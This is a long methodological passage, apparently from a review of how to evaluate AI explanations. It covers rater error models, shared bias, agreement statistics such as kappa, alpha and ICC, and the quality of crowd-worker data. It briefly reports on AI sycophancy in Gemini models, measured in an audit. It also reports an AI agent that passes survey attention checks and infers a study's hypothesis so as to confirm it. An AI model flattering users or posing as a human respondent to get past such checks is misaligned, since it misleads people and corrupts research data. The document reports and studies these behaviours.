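| Many-facet Rasch | Quality lies on one scale, and each rater's severity is constant | Ratings that connect all the raters through shared explanations |

### A large study of neuron descriptions

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, used Bayes' rule to compare five methods of describing neurons in image networks. Showing raters only the strongest activations measures recall alone, as Oikarinen and colleagues had pointed out in earlier work. They therefore wanted the correlation, over a whole collection of 50,000 photographs, between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept in its description:

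correlation = average of (standardised activation × standardised label)

The label is 1 if the photograph shows the concept and 0 if not. Standardising a value means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Raters cost $0.004 per answer, so three answers for every photograph would cost $600 for one description of one neuron.

Rater errors greatly reduce the measured correlation when a concept is rare. For example, if a neuron responds equally to every lizard and to nothing else, its true correlation with "lizard" is 1. But if 1 per cent of photographs show lizards and raters err 23 per cent of the time, labels from one rater give a correlation of about 0.13, and a majority vote of three raises it only to 0.21.

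Random samples often miss rare concepts, so the researchers used importance sampling, which picks informative photographs more often and gives their answers less weight. A photograph ten times as likely to be picked as in a random sample counts a tenth as much. The most informative photographs are those that contribute most to the correlation, such as strongly activating ones that show the concept.

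Since nobody knew in advance which photographs showed the concept, the study guided its sampling with estimates from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. It mixed this with 20 per cent random sampling, which limits each photograph's weight to five times normal. The method needed about one-thirteenth as many photographs as random sampling to reach the same accuracy, but the benefit depended on how well SigLIP detected the concept. For the concepts it detected best, sampling 180 photographs gave an average error of 9 per cent of the true correlation, compared with 68 per cent for random sampling. For those it detected worst, the error was 27 per cent with both methods.

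**Measuring the error rate.** Nine raters judged each of 600 photographs for each of ten neurons. Their answers differed from the photo collection's labels about 23 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), found a rate of 13 per cent for five neurons that detected clear concepts such as lizards. An error rate measured on a few easy concepts may therefore underestimate the rate for others. The collection's labels also contain mistakes and ambiguities, which may account for some of the 23 per cent.

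To compute the correlation, the researchers labelled each photograph with the probability that the concept was present, calculated with Bayes' rule, instead of a plain yes or no. If the concept has a 5 per cent chance of being present before anyone answers, and raters err 23 per cent of the time, the label is 0.66 after three yeses, 0.15 after two yeses and a no, and 0.015 after one yes and two noes. This cut the number of answers needed per photograph to about a third.

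*Beyond Top Activations* also tried giving each photograph its own error rate, since some are harder to judge than others. The results were slightly worse, and the paper suggests that even nine answers per photograph may be too few to estimate these rates.

The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two networks, with five descriptions per neuron, 180 photographs per description and three raters per photograph. It cost $2,160, whereas random sampling and majority vote would have cost about $90,000 for similar accuracy. Pilot data suggest that an estimated correlation would still be off by about 20 to 25 per cent on average. This error matters less for the average over 100 neurons than for any one neuron's score.

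Linear Explanations performed best. The study limited it to one concept per neuron, the one that best fits the whole range of the neuron's activations. Two methods that use language models, DnD and MAIA, did not beat the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods focus on the strongest activations and so produce descriptions that are too specific. The descriptions also varied more in quality, and MAIA sometimes described a neuron as having "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters could not look for in a photograph.

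### Did the image model favour the winner?

SigLIP guided the sampling, and its estimates were the starting probabilities for Bayes' rule in the main analysis. But the winning method also uses a version of SigLIP to find its descriptions. If SigLIP wrongly detects lizards in certain photographs, that error could both lead the method to the description "lizard" and raise that description's score.

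The sampling is unlikely to have favoured the winner much, because the weights remove its effect on average. The starting probabilities are a bigger worry, since no later step removes them. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the same 5 per cent starting probability for every photograph. The table gives the average correlations with both:

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP start | ResNet-50, equal start | ViT-B-16, SigLIP start | ViT-B-16, equal start |
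|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | **0.180** | **0.126** | **0.245** | **0.102** |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations still comes first on both networks. On ResNet-50, the runner-up changes from INVERT to CLIP-Dissect, although CLIP-Dissect and two other methods have almost the same score. Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 0.044 to 0.024 on ResNet-50 and from 0.088 to 0.008 on ViT-B-16, and is no longer significant on either (p = 0.06 and 0.43). Its leads over the other three methods remain significant.

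The human answers support the claim that Linear Explanations beats INVERT, DnD and MAIA, but whether it beats CLIP-Dissect remains uncertain. The tests treated the methods' scores as independent samples, but all five methods described the same neurons, so comparing them neuron by neuron might have given a clearer answer.

The shrinking lead does not prove that SigLIP was biased towards its own descriptions, because good starting probabilities remove noise, which should raise the scores of accurate descriptions most. INVERT relies on the collection's labels instead of SigLIP, yet its score on ResNet-50 rose by half when SigLIP supplied the starting probabilities, a slightly larger proportional gain than the winner's.

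*Beyond Top Activations* also reports nearly the same results when the starting probabilities come from SigLIP 2, but this is a newer model of the same family and may share SigLIP's mistakes. A better check would leave SigLIP out of the evaluation by sampling photographs according to activation alone and using equal starting probabilities. In simulations, sampling by activation was less efficient than using SigLIP but still much better than random sampling. The researchers could also have asked raters to judge a version of Linear Explanations that uses the collection's labels, which they had scored automatically but left out of the human study.

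The absolute scores depend even more on the starting probabilities. The winner's score on ViT-B-16 is 0.245 with one choice and 0.102 with the other. A researcher can use such a study to compare methods, but not to measure how well the descriptions fit.

### A bias that all raters share

All of these models infer the truth partly from agreement, so they assume that raters have no common reason to be wrong, such as a preference for fluent text. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) states that errors must come from slips or inattention, not from a systematic bias related to the content.

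Suppose three raters judge 400 explanations, half of which are true. Half of the true explanations and half of the false ones are fluent, and the rest are clumsy. Each rater answers "true" for 90 per cent of the fluent explanations and 10 per cent of the clumsy ones, regardless of whether the explanations are true. The Dawid-Skene model divides the explanations into two groups within which the raters' answers are independent, and here those groups are the fluent and the clumsy explanations. It labels the fluent group as true and so estimates that each rater is right 90 per cent of the time. When all three raters answer "true", the model gives a 99.9 per cent probability that the explanation is true, but only half of those explanations are.

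If raters share a preference for fluent explanations, adding more raters would only increase the model's confidence that the fluent but false ones are true. Adding item difficulty to the model would not help, because the raters' agreement would still count as evidence that those explanations are true. A many-facet Rasch model would correct for differences in severity between raters but leave the shared preference in the quality scores.

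The same problem arises when the judges are language models. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give the example of judges that all favour the longer of two answers. They prove that if such a bias persists, a method that treats judgements as independent can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong answer. Adding more judges with the same bias may not help, because they would approve the answer whether or not it was right.

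A bias shared by only some of the raters can also change the result. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three judges, two of which have similar training data and prompts. A method that treats their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence picks the wrong answer, even with each judge's exact error rates. In the lizard example, if two of the three raters always gave the same answer, three yeses would count as only two, and the chance of a lizard would be 31 per cent instead of 75.

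### Using items with known answers

Researchers can use control explanations to detect a bias that raters share. In the fluency example, the researcher could add 20 controls of each type: true and fluent, true and clumsy, false and fluent, and false and clumsy. The raters would accept about 18 of the 20 fluent false ones. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate over all the controls would both be about 50 per cent, so the researcher could not use a yes to judge whether an explanation is true.

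If all the true controls were fluent and all the false ones clumsy, the same raters would score 90 per cent and appear excellent. Researchers can easily make this mistake by using a model's polished accounts as the true controls and writing the false ones in a hurry.

Twenty controls of each type are enough to reveal a bias this large. Detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 10 to 20 per cent would take about 200 independent answers to each type of false explanation. Answers about the same explanation are not independent, so the researcher should add explanations, not just raters.

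If raters are biased but can still partly distinguish true explanations from false ones, researchers can correct the results by measuring error rates separately for each type of wording. Suppose raters accept 95 per cent of the fluent true controls and 70 per cent of the fluent false ones. A rater's acceptance of a fluent explanation then multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. If raters accept 60 per cent of the clumsy true controls and 20 per cent of the clumsy false ones, acceptance of a clumsy explanation multiplies the odds by 3. The correction works only for biases that the researcher thought of and built into the controls.

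A related method by Yang and colleagues jointly tracks the possibility that an answer is right and the possibility that a shared bias is supporting it. It uses both to decide whether to ask for another check, get a fresh answer or refer the case to an arbiter. In their experiments, this reduced the combined penalty for errors and checking by an average of 4.65 per cent compared with tracking the two possibilities separately. To use the method, a researcher would need items with known answers to learn how the bias affects judgements.

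### When raters disagree for good reasons

Raters sometimes disagree because an item is ambiguous rather than because someone made an error. For example, one description in the neuron study was "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", and careful raters could differ over whether it fits a photograph of a green frog on a brown log. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes some of the raters' disagreement to this kind of ambiguity and suggests a rating format that allows for items with no single right answer. Paun and colleagues cite studies in which even experts disagreed about how to label a text, and question whether a single correct label always exists.

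When people rate qualities such as clarity, their disagreement may itself be a finding. Suppose six engineers find all the technical explanations in a study clear and four other users find them all unclear, while everyone agrees about the simple ones. A Dawid-Skene model would probably label the technical explanations clear and treat the four users' ratings of them as errors, even though those users reported their own experience correctly. The researcher should report results separately for the two groups, or give the share of people who found each explanation clear.

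An ambiguous explanation may be true of the system on one reading and false on another, even though its truth on either reading doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. Asking raters what they took the explanation to mean, or letting them mark more than one answer as reasonable, can show whether they disagree about the system or about the wording. If they disagree about the wording, the researcher can rewrite the explanation or score each reading separately, instead of using a model of rater error that would yield a single answer.

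## What does agreement between raters show?

Researchers often cite agreement between raters as evidence that the ratings can be trusted. High agreement is a sign that the ratings are reliable, meaning that similar raters would probably give similar answers. Raters who share a bias also agree, though, so agreement is not evidence that the ratings are valid. Low agreement suggests random error, but it can also result from the mix of items or the choice of statistic.

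### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. It does not correct for chance agreement, so two people who tossed coins to approve or reject explanations would score about 50%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own approval rate but ignored the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It suits two raters who sort the same items into categories, and weighted versions give partial credit when their ratings are close on a scale.

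Kappa can reward raters for differing in leniency. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 explanations. If each approves 60, kappa is 0.17, but if one approves 80 and the other 40, it is 0.29. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to this and recommend Krippendorff's alpha, which pools everyone's ratings and is 0.17 in both cases:

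alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha allows any number of raters, missing ratings, and categories, ranks or numbers. For numbers, it squares the differences, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha is 0.76 when the points are treated as ranks but 0.48 when they are treated as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were between neighbouring points.

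The intraclass correlation suits numerical ratings. It is the share of the variance (V) in ratings that comes from real differences between items. *Intraclass correlations* (1979) distinguishes six forms. One important choice is whether differences in leniency count as error:

consistency = V(items) / [V(items) + V(error)]

absolute agreement = V(items) / [V(items) + V(raters) + V(error)]

If one rater scores three explanations 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.67. Consistency is enough for ranking explanations that the same people rated. Researchers need absolute agreement to compare scores with a fixed standard, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out, or when different people rated different explanations. In *Updated guidelines on selecting an ICC for interrater reliability*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and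 Van der Ark (2022) recommend nearly always treating raters as a sample from a larger group. They also cover designs in which raters judge different items.

| Measure | Data it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two raters, categories | Ignores agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories | Low when one answer is very common; can reward differences in leniency |
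| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, missing ratings, any type of scale | Low when one answer is very common |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more raters, numerical scores | Low when the items are much alike; its forms can give very different values |

### Why 85 per cent agreement can give a kappa of 0.17

Suppose two raters judge 200 explanations:

| | B approves | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
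| **A approves** | 165 | 15 |
| **A rejects** | 15 | 5 |

Suppose two raters each approve 90 per cent of the explanations and agree on 85 per cent. If they approved 90 per cent at random, they would both approve 81 per cent and both reject 1 per cent, so chance agreement is 82 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low value is informative because B rejected only five of the 20 explanations that A rejected. The raters agree mainly because they approve nearly everything, so they would be of little use for finding bad explanations.

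Raters can agree on most items and still have a kappa below zero. *BanTMedQA* (2026) reports an extreme case from a medical question-answering benchmark. Two raters each approved 95.0 per cent of the pairs they checked and agreed on 90.4 per cent. Chance alone would give 90.5 per cent agreement, so kappa was −0.011. This also happens on rating scales. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) tests a system for extracting legal reasoning from court judgments. Two sets of ratings of the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6 per cent of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Another measure in the same study had well-spread values and a kappa of 0.91.

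*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes a dispute over kappa when the items being rated hardly differ. The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if every one were a guess. Kraemer and colleagues reply that no measure can easily show high reliability for such items.

Kappa depends on the mix of accurate and inaccurate explanations as well as on the raters' skill. Suppose two raters are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently. They will agree on 82 per cent of explanations whatever the mix, but kappa will be 0.64 if half the explanations are accurate and 0.25 if 95 per cent are. Kappas from studies with different mixes are therefore not comparable. A study can avoid most of the problem by including plenty of inaccurate explanations.

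### Do other corrections for chance work better?

Two popular alternatives keep kappa's formula but change the estimate of chance agreement. For yes-or-no answers, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) always sets it to 50 per cent. Gwet's AC1 sets it to 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of approvals. In the example with 200 explanations, PABAK is 0.70 and AC1 is 0.82.

Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that PABAK and AC1 can both be positive even when raters answer at random, if the raters favour the same answer. Two raters who each approved 90 per cent of items at random would get a kappa of 0, a PABAK of 0.64 and an AC1 of 0.78. *BanTMedQA* reports an AC1 of 0.894 for its raters, but random approval at their rate would give 0.895. *BanTMedQA* does not claim that its AC1 shows high agreement beyond chance.

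The best experimental evidence against kappa comes from *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022). Over 300 people compared the lengths of bars on a screen, and the researchers resampled their answers into 384 sessions with 100 pairs of ratings each. The researchers assumed that raters who agreed on a wrong answer were guessing, and that guessing produced as many right agreements as wrong ones. They therefore defined true reliability as total agreement minus twice the wrong agreement.

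Percentage agreement explained 84 per cent of the variance in true reliability, AC1 72 per cent, and kappa and alpha only 31 per cent. True reliability averaged 0.56, while kappa averaged 0.24.

However, this definition largely decides the dispute in advance. If two people approved every explanation in a set of 99 true ones and one false one, their true reliability would be 98 per cent, even though they had not distinguished between the explanations. This evidence is therefore not a good reason to prefer percentage agreement when studying whether raters can tell good explanations from bad.

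Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the data, and reporting it with the percentage agreement, the share of each answer and at least one alternative coefficient. For yes-or-no judgements of explanations, the full two-by-two table takes little space and lets readers calculate all of these.

### One rater or an average of several

The average of several raters is more reliable than a single rater. If one rater has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

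R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Cronbach's alpha has the same form, with questionnaire items in place of raters. Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a target:

k = R × (1 − r) / [r × (1 − R)]

Raising reliability from 0.3 to 0.8 takes 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.2) = 9.3 raters, so ten in practice.

In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, the reliability of accuracy ratings was 0.25 for one rater and 0.50 for the average of three, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. For relevance ratings, reliability was 0.15 for one rater and 0.35 for the average of three, and reaching 0.8 would take 22 raters.

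Averaged ratings can pass a reliability threshold even when individual raters barely agree. *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance* set a cut-off of 0.7. For the dogs' control, the averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.75, but a single rater's ratings had a reliability of only 0.17, which implies that about 15 raters were averaged. The scores of one pair of raters had a correlation of −0.66. The average may still be useful, but anyone who later relies on a single rater will get the lower reliability, so papers should report both figures.

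The formula assumes that additional raters are as good as the original ones and that their errors are independent. It treats any bias shared by all raters as reliability.

### More raters or more inputs?

Spearman-Brown treats all disagreement as one kind of error. Generalizability theory separates the sources of error, which helps researchers decide where to spend their money. Suppose several explanation methods explain the same inputs, and every rater judges every explanation. The aim is to compare the methods' average scores. A lenient rater or an easy input raises the scores of all methods about equally, so these effects cancel. What remains is:

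error variance = V(method × input) / inputs + V(method × rater) / raters + V(residual) / (inputs × raters)

reliability = V(method) / [V(method) + error variance]

V(method × input) is large if each method does well on some inputs and badly on others. V(method × rater) is large if raters prefer different methods. Researchers can estimate all these variances in a pilot study. Suppose they are 0.10 for method, 0.40 for method × input, 0.05 for method × rater and 1.00 for the residual:

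| Design | Ratings per method | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs, 10 raters | 100 | 0.65 |
| 10 inputs, 40 raters | 400 | 0.70 |
| 40 inputs, 10 raters | 400 | 0.85 |
| 40 inputs, 40 raters who each judge 10 inputs | 400 | 0.88 |

With ten inputs, even unlimited raters would not raise reliability above 0.71, because the result would still depend on which inputs the researcher chose. If the values for method × input and method × rater were swapped, extra raters would help more than extra inputs.

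In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied such choices for machine translation, using nearly 140,000 annotations by professional translators. They focused on whether a repeated study would rank the systems in the same order.

The same reasoning applies when language models do the rating. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. Four judge models each scored 1,200 responses three times. Real differences between responses accounted for 67 per cent of the variance in scores. The rest was split roughly evenly between differences among the judges and variation in each judge's repeated scores. By these figures, three scores from one judge have a reliability of about 0.75, compared with about 0.86 for one score from each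 of three judges.

Keough's main data set also shows how reusing the same inputs limits precision. It contains 8,830 responses to only 350 prompts, so it gives about as much precision as 1,716 independent responses. Keough acknowledges that the published confidence intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 2.3.

### Weak correlations with automatic metrics

Researchers often test an automatic metric by correlating it with human scores. A weak correlation may mean that the metric measures something else, or that the human scores are noisy. The attenuation formula for random error helps to separate the two, as it did for plausibility and precision. With a true correlation of 1, it gives the highest correlation to expect:

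ceiling = √(reliability of human scores × reliability of metric)

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the ceiling on the observed correlation is √0.30, or about 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.30 then implies a true correlation of about 0.30/0.55, or 0.55. If both reliabilities were 0.9, the same observed correlation would imply a true correlation of 0.33, so noise would explain little of the metric's weak result.

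The reliability in the formula must be that of the scores the researcher correlated. Suppose a metric with no random error has a correlation of 0.30 with the average of three raters. If that average has a reliability of 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.42. Using the single-rater reliability of 0.25 by mistake would give 0.60.

Correcting a correlation for noise also widens its confidence interval. With 50 explanations, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.53. Dividing by 0.55 gives 0.04 to 0.97, which is consistent with almost no relationship or a nearly perfect one. If people and the metric both score explanations higher for being long, the correlation overstates how well the metric measures accuracy, and correcting for noise increases the overstatement.

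### Can a model agree with people better than they agree with each other?

Five people also rated 73 of the responses in Keough's audit. The main model judge's agreement with the human consensus on whether a response challenged the user or went along had a kappa of 0.78, while pairs of people averaged 0.58. This comparison favours the model because a consensus has less random error than any one rater. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a model as good as a typical person would score about 0.68 against the consensus of three others. A fairer test would compare each person with the consensus of the remaining raters.

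The kappa of 0.78 is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.00. By the human consensus, only nine responses were sycophantic, and the model missed three. One more miss would have lowered kappa to 0.69, and one fewer would have raised it to 0.86. The raters included Keough and three family members, so Keough treats the result as a consistency check, not independent evidence.

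Agreement was also much lower on severity than on the verdict. On the five-point sycophancy scale, the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.21, and the model's scores correlated at only 0.23 with the average human rating. If we take 0.21 as the reliability of one rater, correcting for human error raises that correlation only to about 0.34. The high kappa for the verdict therefore gives little support to the severity scores, which are the main subject of the audit.

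Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their study of predictions from explanations, between GPT-4 and individual people. On yes-or-no questions, human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.50 and with GPT-4 at 0.49. On a second task, about which of two replies a model would prefer, they agreed with one another at 0.27 and with GPT-4 at 0.30. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was less noisy than people on the second task, and used it instead of human annotators there. Their conclusion would follow if the errors were independent and the gap were real, but a difference of 0.03 is weak evidence. With people agreeing at only 0.27, even an average of three annotators would have a reliability of about 0.52.

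### What counts as good enough?

Chen and colleagues call the agreement between their human raters "moderate" on the first task and "fair" on the second. These words match a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries are arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1, which often gives much higher values than kappa for the same data.

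Other researchers require an alpha of at least 0.67 or 0.80. In the newspaper example, alpha was 0.76, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate a 1 per cent chance that the true value is below 0.70 and a 95 per cent chance that it is below 0.80, so the data very probably meet the 0.67 cut-off but not the 0.80 one.

The reliability a study needs also depends on how it will use the scores, so a fixed cut-off doesn't suit every study. If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, one rating is not enough to judge an individual explanation safely, but averages over many raters and inputs may still rank explanation methods well. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, suggest deriving the required reliability from the error a study can tolerate. They started with 300 time measurements that experts had made from video, added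 different amounts of random and systematic error to simulate 4,900 evaluators, and calculated how agreement related to error. A researcher studying explanations could simulate noisy ratings in the same way and find the reliability at which the better of two methods usually scores higher.

Cut-offs can also encourage researchers to raise agreement in ways that make a study less informative, such as choosing easy items or defining the task so narrowly that raters no longer use their own judgement. Detailed instructions can have a similar effect. Keough's rubric described only points 1, 3 and 5 of the five-point sycophancy scale, and the four model judges gave a 2 or a 4 in at most 3.3 per cent of votes. The main judge's three votes on each response agreed at about 0.83, on a version of kappa for several raters, but the scale in effect had only three points.

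Low agreement, in turn, can come from an ambiguous explanation, and training raters to agree would then hide the fault.

### Repeating a human evaluation

The most direct way to test reliability is to repeat the study with new raters. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeats a human evaluation of a tool for detecting translation errors. It notes that most work on reproducibility has dealt with automatic measures. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites a paper by Anya Belz and colleagues whose title lists missing information, unresponsive authors and experimental flaws as obstacles to repeating human evaluations.

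Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated part of a study of written explanations for fact-checking verdicts. Three new raters ranked a human-written explanation and two models' explanations for each of 40 claims, according to how well they covered the important points. The table shows the average ranks, where lower is better:

| | Human-written | Model trained jointly to explain and fact-check | Model trained only to explain |
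|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Repeat | 1.58 | 1.83 | 2.03 |

The models came out in the same order in both studies, although alpha was only 0.26 in the original and 0.35 in the repeat. Applying a fixed cut-off for alpha would have meant rejecting both sets of ratings. Yet all six raters ranked the jointly trained model above the other on average, which would happen about 1.6 per cent of the time if each rater were equally likely to favour either one.

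For individual explanations, the average ranks from the two panels had a correlation of 0.54. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average ranks on these claims a reliability of about 0.53 for the original panel and 0.62 for the new one. The highest correlation to expect is then about 0.57, so the panels agreed almost as closely as the reliability of their ratings allowed. But both panels judged coverage, so their agreement is no evidence that the explanations described how the models reached their verdicts.

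If researchers publish the individual ratings, others can at least check the coefficients without a new study. The first version of Keough's paper reported a kappa of 0.71 among three human raters. Keough later withdrew that figure because the released data did not reproduce it. It appears to have come from an early draft that used 18 responses and left out a fourth rater who agreed with nobody. The new version reports an average of 0.58 and discloses that this also leaves out a pair of raters, one of whom gave the same answer to all 18 items they shared. Counting that pair as zero lowers the average to 0.52.

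## How do crowd workers and their working conditions distort results?

Many of the studies described so far recruited people through crowdsourcing platforms, websites where anyone can sign up to do short tasks for money. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where Kim and colleagues recruited 950 people to judge visual explanations. Amazon scheduled MTurk to close permanently on 30 September 2026, but much of the published evidence comes from its workers, and other platforms share some of its problems. Participants who hurry, have seen similar studies before or hand the task to a language model can bias results in one direction as well as add random error.

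### Careless answers lean towards yes

Some participants satisfice, meaning they settle for the first acceptable answer. They may call an explanation accurate because it is on topic. Others barely read the question and say yes more often than no, perhaps because a yes often qualifies people for further paid studies. This biases results toward yes, whereas random answers would mostly add noise.

*Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) repeated a US government survey in which 4 per cent of people said they had drunk or gargled household cleaner. The researchers added trap questions, such as whether the respondent ate concrete for its iron. Among 1,288 respondents, their checks flagged everyone who reported swallowing cleaner as a problematic respondent. Several of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which sells screened samples.

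Suppose attentive participants in a study accept 20 per cent of false explanations, but one participant in ten says yes to everything. The measured acceptance rate will be 28 per cent. Acquiescence alone may also produce a link between trust and understanding in the results. Trap questions take participants only seconds to answer, but researchers have to test them first. Litman and colleagues used only those that over 95 per cent of attentive people answered as expected.

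### Paying by the task

Platforms usually pay a fixed sum per task, so people who work faster earn more per hour. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, compared about 2,600 people from five sources. On three platforms they paid $0.96 for a survey that should take eight minutes, or $7.20 an hour, so anyone who finished in four minutes earned twice that rate.

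Reading every question took at least three minutes, but 17 per cent of MTurk workers, 10 per cent of people on Prolific (a rival platform) and 18 per cent of students finished sooner. The students took part for course credit, which also rewards finishing, so money isn't the only reason people rush.

Evidence on whether higher pay improves data is mixed. Douglas and colleagues cite one study in which MTurk workers gave better data for more money, and an older one in which personality scales were about as internally consistent as in person, even when workers earned one cent per survey. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes relying on the platform for a full-time income after an illness and having no meaningful choice about the low pay. Someone in that position has a financial reason to rush through a long explanation.

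A researcher can base pay on how long careful readers take in a pilot. Raising pay from $0.96 to $1.92 each for 300 people would cost about $375, including the 30 per cent fee that Prolific charged in the 2023 study. A bonus for correct answers also rewards care, but it requires an answer key and gives participants a reason to consult a language model.

### Participants who have seen it before

In the same study, the median participant on CloudResearch reported taking 800 surveys in the past year. The median was 170 on Prolific, 130 on MTurk and 3 among students. On the three platforms, the researchers had admitted only people with at least 100 completed surveys, which is common practice.

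Experience does not seem to make people careless, since CloudResearch supplied some of the best data. But a participant who has seen deliberately false explanations in one study may watch for them in the next and spot more than an ordinary user would. Researchers can block the account numbers of earlier participants, but this shrinks the pool, and platforms rarely share these numbers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026) reports that Litman's team also found people buying and selling MTurk accounts on Facebook.

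Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find. If they rate a plain explanation and then an elaborate one on the same questions, the purpose is fairly obvious, and a cooperative person may favour the elaborate one. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could also infer a study's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it.

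Showing each person only one kind of explanation hides the comparison, but it takes many more people. Suppose n people rate both kinds, and their two ratings have a correlation of r. To estimate the difference equally precisely from people who each rate one kind, the study needs:

number of people = 2n / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, that is four times as many.

### Where the participants come from

Douglas and colleagues tested participants' attention in several ways. One item told them to select "strongly agree". Participants also watched a 75-second video and were later asked to pick the description that matched it from three options.

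| Source | Followed the instruction | Recalled the video | Met all quality criteria | Cost per person who met them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 94% | 52% | 26% | $4.36 |
| CloudResearch | 97% | 82% | 62% | $2.00 |
| Prolific | 98% | 83% | 68% | $1.90 |
| Qualtrics | 93% | 75% | 53% | $8.17 |
| Students | 89% | 73% | 53% | $0 |

The 26 per cent figure understates the quality of MTurk data. To meet all the criteria, participants needed a location that no other participant shared and had to say that their own data were good, so honestly admitting distraction counted against them. Remembering the video is a fairer test. If everyone who had forgotten it guessed evenly among the three descriptions, about 28 per cent of MTurk workers remembered it, compared with 75 per cent on Prolific.

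The CloudResearch participants were also MTurk workers, but the company had screened them, so the gap between the first two rows shows how much screening can achieve within one workforce. Approval ratings from past tasks are a weaker filter. As *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out, academics usually pay everyone who finishes, so careless workers keep high ratings.

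A screened panel costs less per usable answer, but changing the source of participants also changes who is judging. Two thirds of the Prolific sample were women, and the Qualtrics sample had an average age of 64. Public survey links are riskier than panels. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey, advertised partly through social media, that drew 32 responses in three weeks and then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

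### Workers who let a language model answer

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked MTurk workers to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers used a language model. Summarising is easy to hand over to a model, so the rate may be lower for tasks such as clicking on a scale. Asking people not to use models helps only partly. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up in which up to 24 per cent still did.

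An AI agent can also take the whole survey. Westwood's agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is sound, and measurements from 2026 support it for some platforms.

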